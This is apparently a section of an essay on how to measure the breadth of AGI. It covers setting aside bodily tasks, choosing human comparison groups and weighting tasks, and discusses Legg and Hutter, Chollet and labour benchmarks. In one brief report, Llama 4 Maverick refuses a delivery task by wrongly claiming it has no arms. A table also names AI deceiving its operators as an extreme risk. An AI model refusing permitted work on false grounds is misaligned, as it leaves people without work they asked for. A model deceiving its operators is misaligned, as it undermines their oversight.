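The table shows both tests applied to a machine that has no body and has failed at the task, except for watching a dial, where the person fails.

| Task | Would the matched person fail? | Would equipment close the gap? | Set aside | Still counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donating blood | Yes | No equipment applies | The whole task | Nothing |
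| Smelling whether fish is fresh | Yes | Probably, with a gas sensor | The smelling | Checking the date and how long the fish was out of the fridge |
| Turning a key in a lock | Yes | Yes, with an arm and cameras | The turning | Working out which key to try |
| Seasoning soup by taste | Partly | Unclear | The tasting | Knowing what to add when a diner calls it flat |
| Driving across town | No, with adapted controls | Yes, for purpose-built systems | Holding the wheel | Watching the road, predicting and deciding |
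| Judging from a description whether a cloth would itch | No | No, the task needs none | Nothing | Everything |
| Comforting a grieving friend in person | Partly | Partly | The hug, and the value of human company | Noticing distress and choosing what to say |
| Learning a job over six months | No | No | Any manual work | Remembering and improving |
| Learning a card game from one demonstration | No | No | Handling the cards | Everything else |
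| Serving on a jury | No | No | Eligibility, under a separate exclusion | Weighing the evidence |
| Noticing that a colleague has left their desk | No, if they can see | No, for the models that Sharrock and colleagues tested | The lack of a camera | Everything, once there is a camera |
| Watching a dial for 30 hours | Does not apply | Does not apply | The machine's advantage in not sleeping | Reading the dial correctly |

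Cooking is a hard case because it involves so many abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test of AGI, and Morris and colleagues note that this needs a robot body. A cook who has lost their sense of taste can still follow a recipe, measure the salt and ask someone else to try the soup, but they can't tell for themselves that it needs lemon. Sensors could measure how salty and acidic the soup is, but it isn't obvious that those measurements are enough to make a soup people like. The judge can leave that question open and still test most of cooking in words. For example, a machine that is told the soup tastes flat and suggests boiling it for another hour lacks knowledge of cooking that doesn't depend on being able to taste.

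People who can't use their legs drive with hand controls, so an AI's lack of limbs is not the main obstacle to driving. Purpose-built systems have already matched human drivers in some places. Holson notes that Waymo had cars on the road in 2009, although he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. Waymo's success doesn't count toward a language model's breadth, which the judge should test separately with a camera feed or a simulator. Todd listed piloting a drone among the things that the models of early 2026 couldn't do. A drone has its own propellers and cameras, so the lack of a body does little to explain that failure.

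An evaluator can ignore small differences in reaction time on most desk work, but not in driving, where braking too late can cause a collision. Burnell and colleagues note that a self-driving car has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly.

Predicting how a fabric feels from a description doesn't require a sense of touch. Told that a jumper is made of coarse, untreated wool, a person who has never had any feeling in their skin could say that most people would find it itchy, because they have heard others complain about wool. The text the machine learned from contains the same complaints. The judge can set aside the different task of telling two fabrics apart by touch.

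Comforting someone in person involves a physical act, a social skill and being human. A friend on the telephone can't give a hug but can still be a great comfort, so lacking a body explains only part of a machine's failure to comfort someone. Some grieving people will want a human with them however well the machine does, and that preference belongs with the tasks that people value because a human does them. A machine that tells a widow to look on the bright side lacks social skill, and the comparison should still count that as a failure.

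*Humanitas ex machina* argues that comparisons limited to what someone can do at a computer leave out social skill, dexterity, smell, touch and taste, and so provide "no human benchmark at all". The objection is justified for social skill, because reading a face or sensing when to stop talking is mental work, and a judge who splits tasks into parts will still count it. The objection is less convincing for smell and dexterity. The essay says that people who lack even a little of these abilities struggle in spaces built for humans. That is often true, but when a staircase stops a wheelchair user, the cause is the building's design rather than a lack of general intelligence.

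A person who couldn't use their hands would still learn a job over months, getting to know the clients, the filing system and the manager's moods. Yet people are most tempted to excuse AI from this task, because human memory and growth seem obviously biological. According to Todd, AI's real weaknesses in early 2026 included projects lasting more than a couple of days and learning from experience beyond roughly a week's worth of context.

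Developers can work around a model's weak memory by letting it reread a very long record of past work. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "contortions" and doesn't accept them as lasting memory, partly because they fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. This may be too strict, since human workers also keep notes. If a model that uses notes does the job as well as a person after six months, it has done the task, though if it fails, the failure can't be put down to a biological difference. Todd also responds to the claim that models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill, and adds that we don't have AGI until someone builds that software.

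### Where published frameworks draw the line

Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this choice "unexplained" and find it puzzling, since physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. Morris and colleagues do note that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind, but neither point is a good justification. A test that omits tasks because machines do them badly no longer measures breadth. A better reason to omit physical tasks is that losing movement doesn't have to narrow a person's mind, as Hawking's case shows.

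*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skill and touch for a similar reason. It aims to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". But it applies this idea inconsistently, because a tenth of its total score is for speed, and the speed tests include simple reaction time and drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A person with a tremor would do badly on the circle test even if their mind were unimpaired.

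The definition also treats the senses unevenly. GPT-4, an older model, scored zero for both vision and hearing, which together make up a fifth of the total, because it couldn't take in images or sounds. A person who could neither see nor hear would also fail most of those tests. In defence of the score, adding a camera would not have helped, since GPT-4 had no means of processing images. But a model could be just as unable to process signals from a touch sensor, and the definition doesn't count that against it.

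The difference may have a practical reason. Holson says that touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras, and far behind them. If this is why a judge leaves touch out, the reason for doing so should weaken as the sensors improve.

Burnell and colleagues choose differently in DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy. They include motor control, of a robot or a living body, but don't develop touch, smell or the sense of temperature in any detail. They accept that all three could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but say that their importance to intelligence is unclear and that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They do list remembering the smells of an event as one of the abilities in the section on memory.

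The taxonomy requires a machine to move a hand but barely covers touch. The peanut-butter robots suggest that this is workable. A judge who uses the taxonomy together with the biological qualification still has to decide how to score a model with no body. Giving it zero for motor control would penalize it for lacking limbs. The judge can either test it on a robot or leave that score blank and note the omission.

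Text raises the opposite problem, because a language model takes it in directly, whereas people have to pick out the letters with their eyes or fingers. Burnell and colleagues describe the model's task as, in one sense, an easier version of reading. They require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who sees the same text on a page. This compares how well each reader understands the words, regardless of how the words reach them. The taxonomy tests recognising words in an image separately, so a model that can follow a contract but can't read a photographed road sign would still lose credit for the sign.

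### Excluding too much, or only on one side

An exclusion that stretches to fit each failure makes the comparison meaningless. When a judge removes excused tasks from the list, the formula for breadth becomes:

breadth = tasks passed ÷ (tasks on the list − tasks excused)

If the judge excuses every task that the machine fails, only the tasks it passes are counted, and its breadth is always 100 per cent. A pocket calculator that passes one task out of twelve would get a perfect score if the judge excused the other eleven.

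Sharrock and colleagues saw a small example of this kind of excuse when Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter on the grounds that it had no arms, although its instructions described the robot it was controlling. Four of the other models completed the full delivery in two out of five attempts with the same armless robot. Other excuses are fair. Some models tried to drive the robot down stairs, but they began to avoid stairs once the researchers told them that it had wheels. A person who didn't know that the robot had wheels might have made the same mistake.

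The judge can keep the exclusions from being stretched by listing them before any results come in and dropping each excluded task for both the person and the machine. Anyone who wants to add an exclusion later should have to show that it passes both tests.

An exclusion is harder to spot when it is one-sided, removing tasks that need a human body but keeping those that need a computer's hardware. Machines have physical advantages over people that are as much a matter of hardware as human hands are. Genewein and colleagues' list of these advantages includes faster input and output, faster internal processing and the ability to run many identical copies.

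Suppose a judge sets 20 tasks. Ten are ordinary desk tasks, five need hands, and five no single person could finish in time, such as answering 5,000 letters by noon. The person completes nine desk tasks and all five that need hands. The machine completes seven desk tasks and, by running many copies of itself, all five that no single person could finish in time.

| Tasks the judge counts | Person | Machine |
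|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All except those that need hands | 9 of 15 (60%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Desk tasks only | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The machine comes out ahead only when the judge excludes the person's physical advantage but counts the machine's. Few judges would deliberately put 5,000 letters on a list, but a very short time limit on an ordinary task has the same effect.

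Genewein and colleagues' list also includes working memory and memorisation, which are not physical in this sense. If the judge marks a machine down for forgetting, the judge has to give credit to a machine that remembers well. The judge should also credit what a machine has learned from the shared experience of its copies, just as a person gets credit for what they learned from books.

Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's argument that people communicate so slowly that they have had to develop deep internal models of the world and of one another. If Lawrence is right, a limit of the human body has helped shape the human mind, and no list of exclusions can fully separate the two. A judge can still leave speed and copying out of the measure of breadth and report them separately. Genewein and colleagues expect both advantages to grow with computing power, so including them could make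 a machine's measured breadth rise from year to year even if it never learned to do anything new.

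## Choosing which humans to compare with

A chess program with a rating of 1,500 beats most people who know the rules and loses to any grandmaster, so whether it plays at a human level depends on which humans it is compared with. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects older evidence that people differ widely on tasks that need thought. It gives chess ratings of about 800 for a beginner and 2,800 for a world champion. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Matching "some human or other" is no achievement, because the range includes people in comas, who fail at nearly everything.

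Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has suggested that on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side. If he is right, the choice of comparison group hardly matters, since a machine that catches up with the least able adult will soon overtake the most able one. But AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and that Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range.

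Board games may be unusual, and Shane Legg expects AI as a whole to move faster from typical to exceptional human ability. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his two milestones. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, can also match exceptional feats such as composing symphonies. If he is right, two people using different milestones could agree about every test result and still disagree for up to six years about whether AGI has arrived.

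### Should a definition include most people?

The post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to definitions that require an AGI to do anything that any human can do. Einstein was a human, so the machine would have to be a genius at physics and at everything else that anybody excels at. The post calls it an "accidental sleight-of-hand" when people present AGI as the point where machines reach human level, then say it is far off because machines can't do things that almost no human can do.

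The post's author prefers separate terms for increasing levels of ability. "Baby AGI" solves unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average, and the author thinks it already existed in 2025. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but might lack long-term memory or perception. "Strong AGI" does everything the average person can do on a computer. A system that matched the smartest humans at everything would count as a superintelligence.

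One reader replied that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans, because most humans can't do any of the interesting things that humanity does. The reader added that people who have spent years reading about how AGI might kill everyone will assume the word means something that powerful. The author answered that such warnings are mostly about superintelligence, the term Nick Bostrom used in his book on the subject.

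Legg's definition refers to typical people and Gubrud's to the human brain, so these older definitions don't settle which humans to compare with. The distinction between breadth and depth is more useful. Einstein differed from his neighbours mostly in his depth in one subject, and his range of abilities may have been no wider than theirs. A definition that measures range gives no grounds for excluding the neighbours, so the post is right about the word "general". But the reader was worried about power, which depends much more on depth, and anyone judging AI with that worry should choose a different comparison group.

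### A typical person or a composite

Anyone who compares AI with "the average human" still has to choose between a typical person and a composite who is at the median in every respect and may not exist. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for average men among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, using ten body measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he fell roughly within the middle 30 per cent.

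Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest circumference, and 143 had an average sleeve length too. After nine measurements two men remained, and the tenth eliminated both. If the measurements had been unrelated, Daniels could have expected an average of about 0.05 men to remain after nine. Two remained because body measurements tend to be correlated.

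People who are strong in one mental ability also tend to be strong in others, which matters when a judge requires a machine to beat the median person at everything. Suppose the judge measures ten faculties and asks how many people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, each would be like a coin toss, and the answer would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 person in 1,024.

Now suppose instead that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5 and that the scores follow bell curves. The answer rises to 1 in 11, for the following reasons:

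1. Write a person's score on faculty *i* as Xᵢ = (G + Eᵢ) ÷ √2. G is a general ability that affects all ten scores, and Eᵢ affects only one. G and the ten E's are independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero.
2. Any two scores have only G in common, and G accounts for half the variance of each, so their correlation is 0.5.
3. The median score is zero, so a person is above the median on faculty *i* when G is greater than −Eᵢ.
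4. The bell curve is symmetrical, so −Eᵢ follows the same curve as Eᵢ. A person is therefore above the median in all ten faculties when G is the largest of 11 independent draws from one curve.
5. Each of the 11 draws has the same chance of being the largest, so the probability is 1/11.

Both figures are illustrative, since real correlations vary between pairs of abilities. A longer list makes the composite rarer. With 100 tasks instead of ten faculties, the same reasoning gives 1 in 101.

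In the correlated example, a machine that scores exactly at the median in all ten faculties loses to 1 person in 11 at everything and beats 1 in 11 at everything. The other nine are better than the machine at some things and worse at others. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of their human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the system might match far fewer people in all ten at once.

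A typical individual is an easier standard to meet than the median in every ability, because most people are below the median at something. But people with below-average memories still remember where they work, whereas a machine may be unable to form lasting memories. Anyone who compares a machine with a typical individual should therefore also set a minimum for each ability.

### Skills that most people never learn

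Most adults can't speak Finnish, so the median adult scores zero in it. In the formula for breadth, this makes q(x), the score that counts as good enough, zero as well, so even a machine that speaks no Finnish passes. The same happens with playing the oboe and reading X-rays. If a task list includes many specialised skills, comparing a machine with the median adult gives it credit for skills it doesn't have.

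A judge could drop every task that most adults can't do. The remaining tasks, such as giving directions, filling in forms and following a story, would be a reasonable test of everyday ability, but they would leave out much of what people do for a living.

Another reader of the 2025 post suggested requiring an AGI to do every computer task as well as "the median human who has been given one month of training". The reader pointed out that most people don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play at a rating of about 1,000, a little above a beginner's.

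The allowance suits skills that people pick up quickly, but it would still set a very low standard for the skills that take longest to learn. After a month of Finnish, most people could order a coffee but not translate a contract, and after a month of medical school, nobody should be diagnosing patients.

The post's author accepted the idea but replaced the month with "appropriate training". The author added that the machine should get the same training if it needs it, since no system could know, for example, an organisation's classified procedures in advance. This is fairer, but appropriate training for a surgeon takes many years, and by the end the judge is comparing the machine with surgeons rather than average people.

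The trained median person is also a composite, because an ordinary adult could learn any one of 1,000 skills but not all of them. Learning all 1,000 at a month each would take 83 years. A definition by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, which Morris and colleagues quote, avoids this difficulty by requiring an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A machine that had all 1,000 skills but couldn't learn another would pass a comparison with the trained median person but fail Shanahan's test.

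### Adults who already have the skill

For skills like Finnish, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill. They would judge its written English, for example, against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Their framework, Levels of AGI, has five levels above "No AI", and a general system has to meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to reach that level.

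| Level | Standard | Definitions that they place here | Risks that they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's | Human misuse and mistakes in carrying out tasks |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's and Shanahan's | Human misuse and mistakes in carrying out tasks |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None | Job losses and economic disruption |
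| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter | Extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | Artificial superintelligence | Extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators |

"Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level as of September 2023. Those models wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics.

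"Competent" is a more demanding standard than it sounds. If 4 per cent of adults have a skill, and all of them are better at it than everyone else, the median skilled adult outperforms 98 per cent of all adults. The comparison group also changes with each task, from Finnish speakers to chess players to tax accountants. If the list includes many specialised tasks, no living person could reach "Competent", which is only the second of the five levels.

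A comparison group can change without the reader noticing. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert partly because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But their definition of Expert requires it to match the top tenth of people who have the skill, and most people can't draw well.

### Educated adults

Burnell and colleagues proposed a different comparison group for DeepMind's 2026 framework. They want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Sampling widely captures the range of human ability. They limit the sample to adults with this education because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often call for knowledge that people develop fully only as adults, typically with the help of formal education.

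An evaluator could recruit this sample and give everyone the same tasks. The results would show how many people are above the median in every faculty, so the evaluator would not need to assume a correlation between faculties. The sample would still be a poor standard for specialised skills that few of its members have, but this matters less in a framework that mostly tests broad faculties such as attention and reasoning.

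The education requirement also leaves out a large share of the world's adults. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for explicit attention to which people AI includes or excludes, and this requirement is a clear example. A farmer who left school at 12 is as much an example of general intelligence as a high-school graduate. Burnell and colleagues' reasons justify the requirement as a standard for useful machines, but they don't show that general intelligence requires secondary schooling.

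*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades several kinds of AGI definition and gives *A Definition of AGI* high marks for precisely specifying its comparison group, the "well-educated adult." Those marks seem generous, because *A Definition of AGI* says that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything tested, and that "well-educated" doesn't mean having a college degree.

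The paper also says that its standard isn't a superhuman combination of everything that educated people know. Yet its sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto, a standing pose, in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three. The examples are also specific to English and, as the paper acknowledges, not culturally neutral. One of the topics is US history, which a well-educated adult in Jakarta may know much less about than Indonesian history.

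Many evaluators compare AI with whoever is available, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid volunteers online. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose using the world's population instead. They define the difficulty of a question as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of people in the world who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

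Nobody can test the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start with existing results, including those of international school tests. They then use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, based on age, schooling, language and other factors. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best versions made only small errors. This is encouraging, but people who never sit such tests may differ from the sample in ways the check can't detect. On the resulting scales, current AI scores higher relative to humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

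### The best human at each task

Hassabis set the standard much higher in a May 2025 interview (transcript published by The Singju Post). He suggested the term "typical human intelligence" for abilities that about 90 per cent of people have, and said that reaching it would be very important economically. But he reserved "AGI" for a system with the full range of what the human brain can do "as an architecture", including what Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie did. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* later quoted him as requiring all human cognitive abilities.

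*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, similarly defines "full" AGI as matching or beating top experts at essentially all human cognitive tasks. Aguirre acknowledges that no human has this kind of intelligence and suggests imagining the ten most capable people you know of combined into one.

Hassabis's argument from architecture leaves out specialisation. Einstein and Mozart had the same kind of brain, but each spent decades developing it in a different direction, and neither could do the other's work. An equivalent test for AI would train many systems of the same design and let one specialise in physics and another in music. Requiring one system to do both sets a standard that no human brain has met. This may be a good research goal, but it is far above what the average human can do.

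### Which group suits which purpose

The best way to decide whether a system is general is to compare it with typical adults, including their ability to learn new things, because a higher standard would exclude most people. Burnell and colleagues' sample is a practical version of this comparison group, as long as the judge remembers that its members have more schooling than many adults.

For questions about employment, AI should be compared with people who do the job rather than with adults in general, because companies hire programmers for their skills. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares AI agents with professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They succeeded in only 286 of their 558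 recorded attempts at the longer tasks, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to succeed every time. They are also probably more skilled than the staff of many companies, so a machine could perform worse than they did and still compete for ordinary programming jobs.

For questions about risk, the relevant humans are the most capable specialists in the dangerous field, and breadth may hardly matter. *A Definition of AGI* lists "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, separately from AGI because either could arrive first. Morris and colleagues also warn that a system could become dangerous by acquiring strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. The average adult can't design a virus, so a safety team learns very little from knowing that a machine is better at it than the average adult. The team needs to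 know how the machine compares with virologists, even if the machine can't remember conversations from the day before.

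## Choosing the tasks that count towards breadth

A judge might list arithmetic as a single task, list adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing separately, or make a new task for every length of number. The formula for breadth divides the number of tasks a system passes by the number on the list, so the result depends on how finely the judge splits each kind of work.

Suppose two machines attempt eight tasks:

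| Task | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Pass | Fail |
| Subtracting | Pass | Fail |
| Multiplying | Pass | Fail |
| Dividing | Pass | Fail |
| Giving directions | Pass | Pass |
| Summarising a letter | Fail | Pass |
| Planning a week of meals | Fail | Pass |
| Settling a quarrel | Fail | Pass |
| **Total, counting eight tasks** | 5 of 8 (63%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| **Total, counting arithmetic once** | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

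Which machine counts as broader depends on how the judge divides the tasks. If the judge split arithmetic into 1,000 tasks, machine A would pass 1,001 of 1,004 and machine B would pass four, although neither machine's abilities would have changed.

Giving each task a weight makes the choice explicit. Let w(x) be the weight of task x, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then:

breadth = the sum of w(x) over every task in T with s(x) ≥ q(x)

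A judge who splits arithmetic into 1,000 tasks now has to divide its weight among them, so the split doesn't change how these two machines compare. But the judge still has to decide how much weight arithmetic gets. If the other four tasks share the rest equally, machine A is broader when arithmetic has more than three sevenths of the weight (about 43 per cent), and machine B is broader when it has less.

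*The Relativity of AGI* treats the weights as probabilities, so that breadth becomes a system's expected performance on a task drawn at random, within fixed limits on time, computing power and tools. Its author, Angshul Majumdar, argues that arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities can stop a system from counting as AGI. If breadth is measured as the weighted share of tasks passed, small changes can do this only to systems near the pass mark. Moving 1 per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the share by at most one percentage point. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, that could disqualify a system that scores 90.5 per cent but not one that scores 97 per cent.

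Researchers have looked for tasks, and ways to weight them, in four main places: psychologists' lists of mental faculties, paid work, all environments a computer could simulate, and the learning of new tasks.

### Mental faculties

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain these correlations. The usual result, as the AI researcher François Chollet describes it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is a hierarchy of abilities with a single general factor, known as g, at the top. Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties and the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* are lists of such abilities.

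Using faculties gives the judge a reason to group adding with subtracting, since people who can do one can usually do the other. It also keeps the list short, and psychologists already have tests for many faculties, with human results to compare against.

The weakness of this approach is that the groupings come from human scores. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People's results in sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups would correlate, and experts could extract a general fitness factor from them. But those correlations would be little help in predicting the performance of a motorbike, which would win the sprint but couldn't do sit-ups. A machine's mental abilities may be just as uneven. A person who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, but a judge can't assume this of a machine. A machine therefore needs more tests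 of each faculty, and more varied ones, than a person does.

Psychology doesn't determine how much each faculty should count either. Giving ten faculties a tenth each is a convention, and splitting memory in two would give it twice the weight of any other faculty. Chollet also points out that psychologists validate their tests by checking whether they predict things that people value, such as success at school, so a list borrowed from psychology already reflects someone's judgment about what matters.

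### Paid work

If the tasks come from paid work, someone outside the laboratory has already decided that each was worth paying for. A current example is the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real projects from 23 areas of freelance work, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional labour worth over $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project.

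An AI agent receives a client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three of the projects: redesigning an engagement ring around a differently cut stone, animating a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company, and drawing a floor plan with realistic pictures of a new bathroom.

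The evaluators have to look closely. For the bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25 per cent.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent in November 2026, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8 per cent).

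The average adult would probably score close to zero, far below Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent, because most people can't use 3D design software or animate a cartoon. Even the professionals who completed the projects would fail most of those outside their own trade. If Fable 5.2's successes are spread over many of the 23 areas, it already has a wider range of freelance skills than almost any individual. Like Nilsson's employment test, the index is therefore better suited to questions about jobs than to a comparison with the average human.

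The results also show that a task's difficulty for people is a poor predictor of its difficulty for models. On the index, models succeed about as often on projects that took a professional a long time as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety notes that models still cannot transcribe music or playtest a live video game, which skilled people do quickly, but can finish some art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours. Weighting projects by hours of human work would therefore not reliably give more weight to those that are harder for models. The automation rate gives every project the same weight, regardless of how much the client paid.

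Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the 11 domains in *GDPx* because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. The domains include chip design, quantitative trading and biology. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, and they reject weighting tasks by share of the economy or by official lists of occupations. The best model scores 12 per cent on the benchmark.

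Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. But a model can meet some of the requirements without being able to do the job. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

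In autumn 2026 the best models scored 12, 41 or 65 per cent on "real work", depending on the test. The scores differ partly because the tests cover different mixes of work, and partly because their tasks vary in difficulty and evaluators score them differently. Still, anyone who quotes one of these figures as the share of human work that AI can do has chosen how much each kind of work counts without saying so.

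Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole professions. An architect, for example, also has to find out what the client wants and remember months later what the client ruled out.

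OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of such work. But EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company published no GDPval result for Astra, so it is unclear whether the model meets the charter's standard.

Paid work has two further problems as a measure of breadth. It leaves out most of what people do unpaid, such as bringing up children, keeping friends and settling quarrels. It also changes as machines improve. Companies once employed people to do calculations by hand. Almost nobody pays for that now, so a list drawn from today's economy gives hand calculation almost no weight. If prices set the weights, each skill that machines master and make cheap will tend to count for less, and a machine could learn more every year without its measured breadth rising. Goldfeder and colleagues make the related complaint that OpenAI's definition would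 require an evaluator to keep testing against an ever-growing set of tasks.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without a human list by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

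Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate, including random ones, provided that their total reward never exceeds 1.
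- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up".

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

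On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward on any other task. A very basic learning program that records which actions earned rewards would score higher.

The measure weights each environment according to its complexity, so nobody has to decide whether arithmetic is one task or a thousand. It also needs no special clause to set aside bodily differences, because it makes no assumption about which senses or limbs an agent has.

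An evaluator can only approximate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out a further problem, that simple environments dominate the score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer. One environment of 10 bits counts for as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits. A task as complicated as running a household would hardly affect the score.

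The choice of reference machine also affects how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter note that switching to another machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length, so a difference of only 20 bits can multiply it by about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that someone could choose a reference machine on which any single environment almost completely determines an agent's score. If that environment were chess, Deep Blue would score very highly. Legg and Hutter suggested restricting the choice, for example to the machine with the fewest internal states. This would prevent the problem, but the restriction is also a convention.

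Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as unfeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in so many environments. Legg and Hutter propose a scale on which an agent can score low, so this would be a good objection only if they required a score close to the maximum. A more serious problem is that the score has little to do with the human range. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests that AI was arguably already ahead of every individual human on an average over all possible problems. Legg himself later co-wrote the DeepMind taxonomy, which uses human faculties and human test-takers.

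### Learning new tasks

Chollet thinks that any list of known tasks measures the wrong thing. Developers can make a system skilled at a task they know about in advance by building in the necessary knowledge or giving the system enormous amounts of practice. A chess program's strength may therefore be better evidence about its developers than about the program. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its initial knowledge, how much practice it had and how different the test was from the practice.

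If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. To measure how different the test was from the practice, Chollet defines "generalization difficulty":

GD = H(S | P) ÷ H(S)

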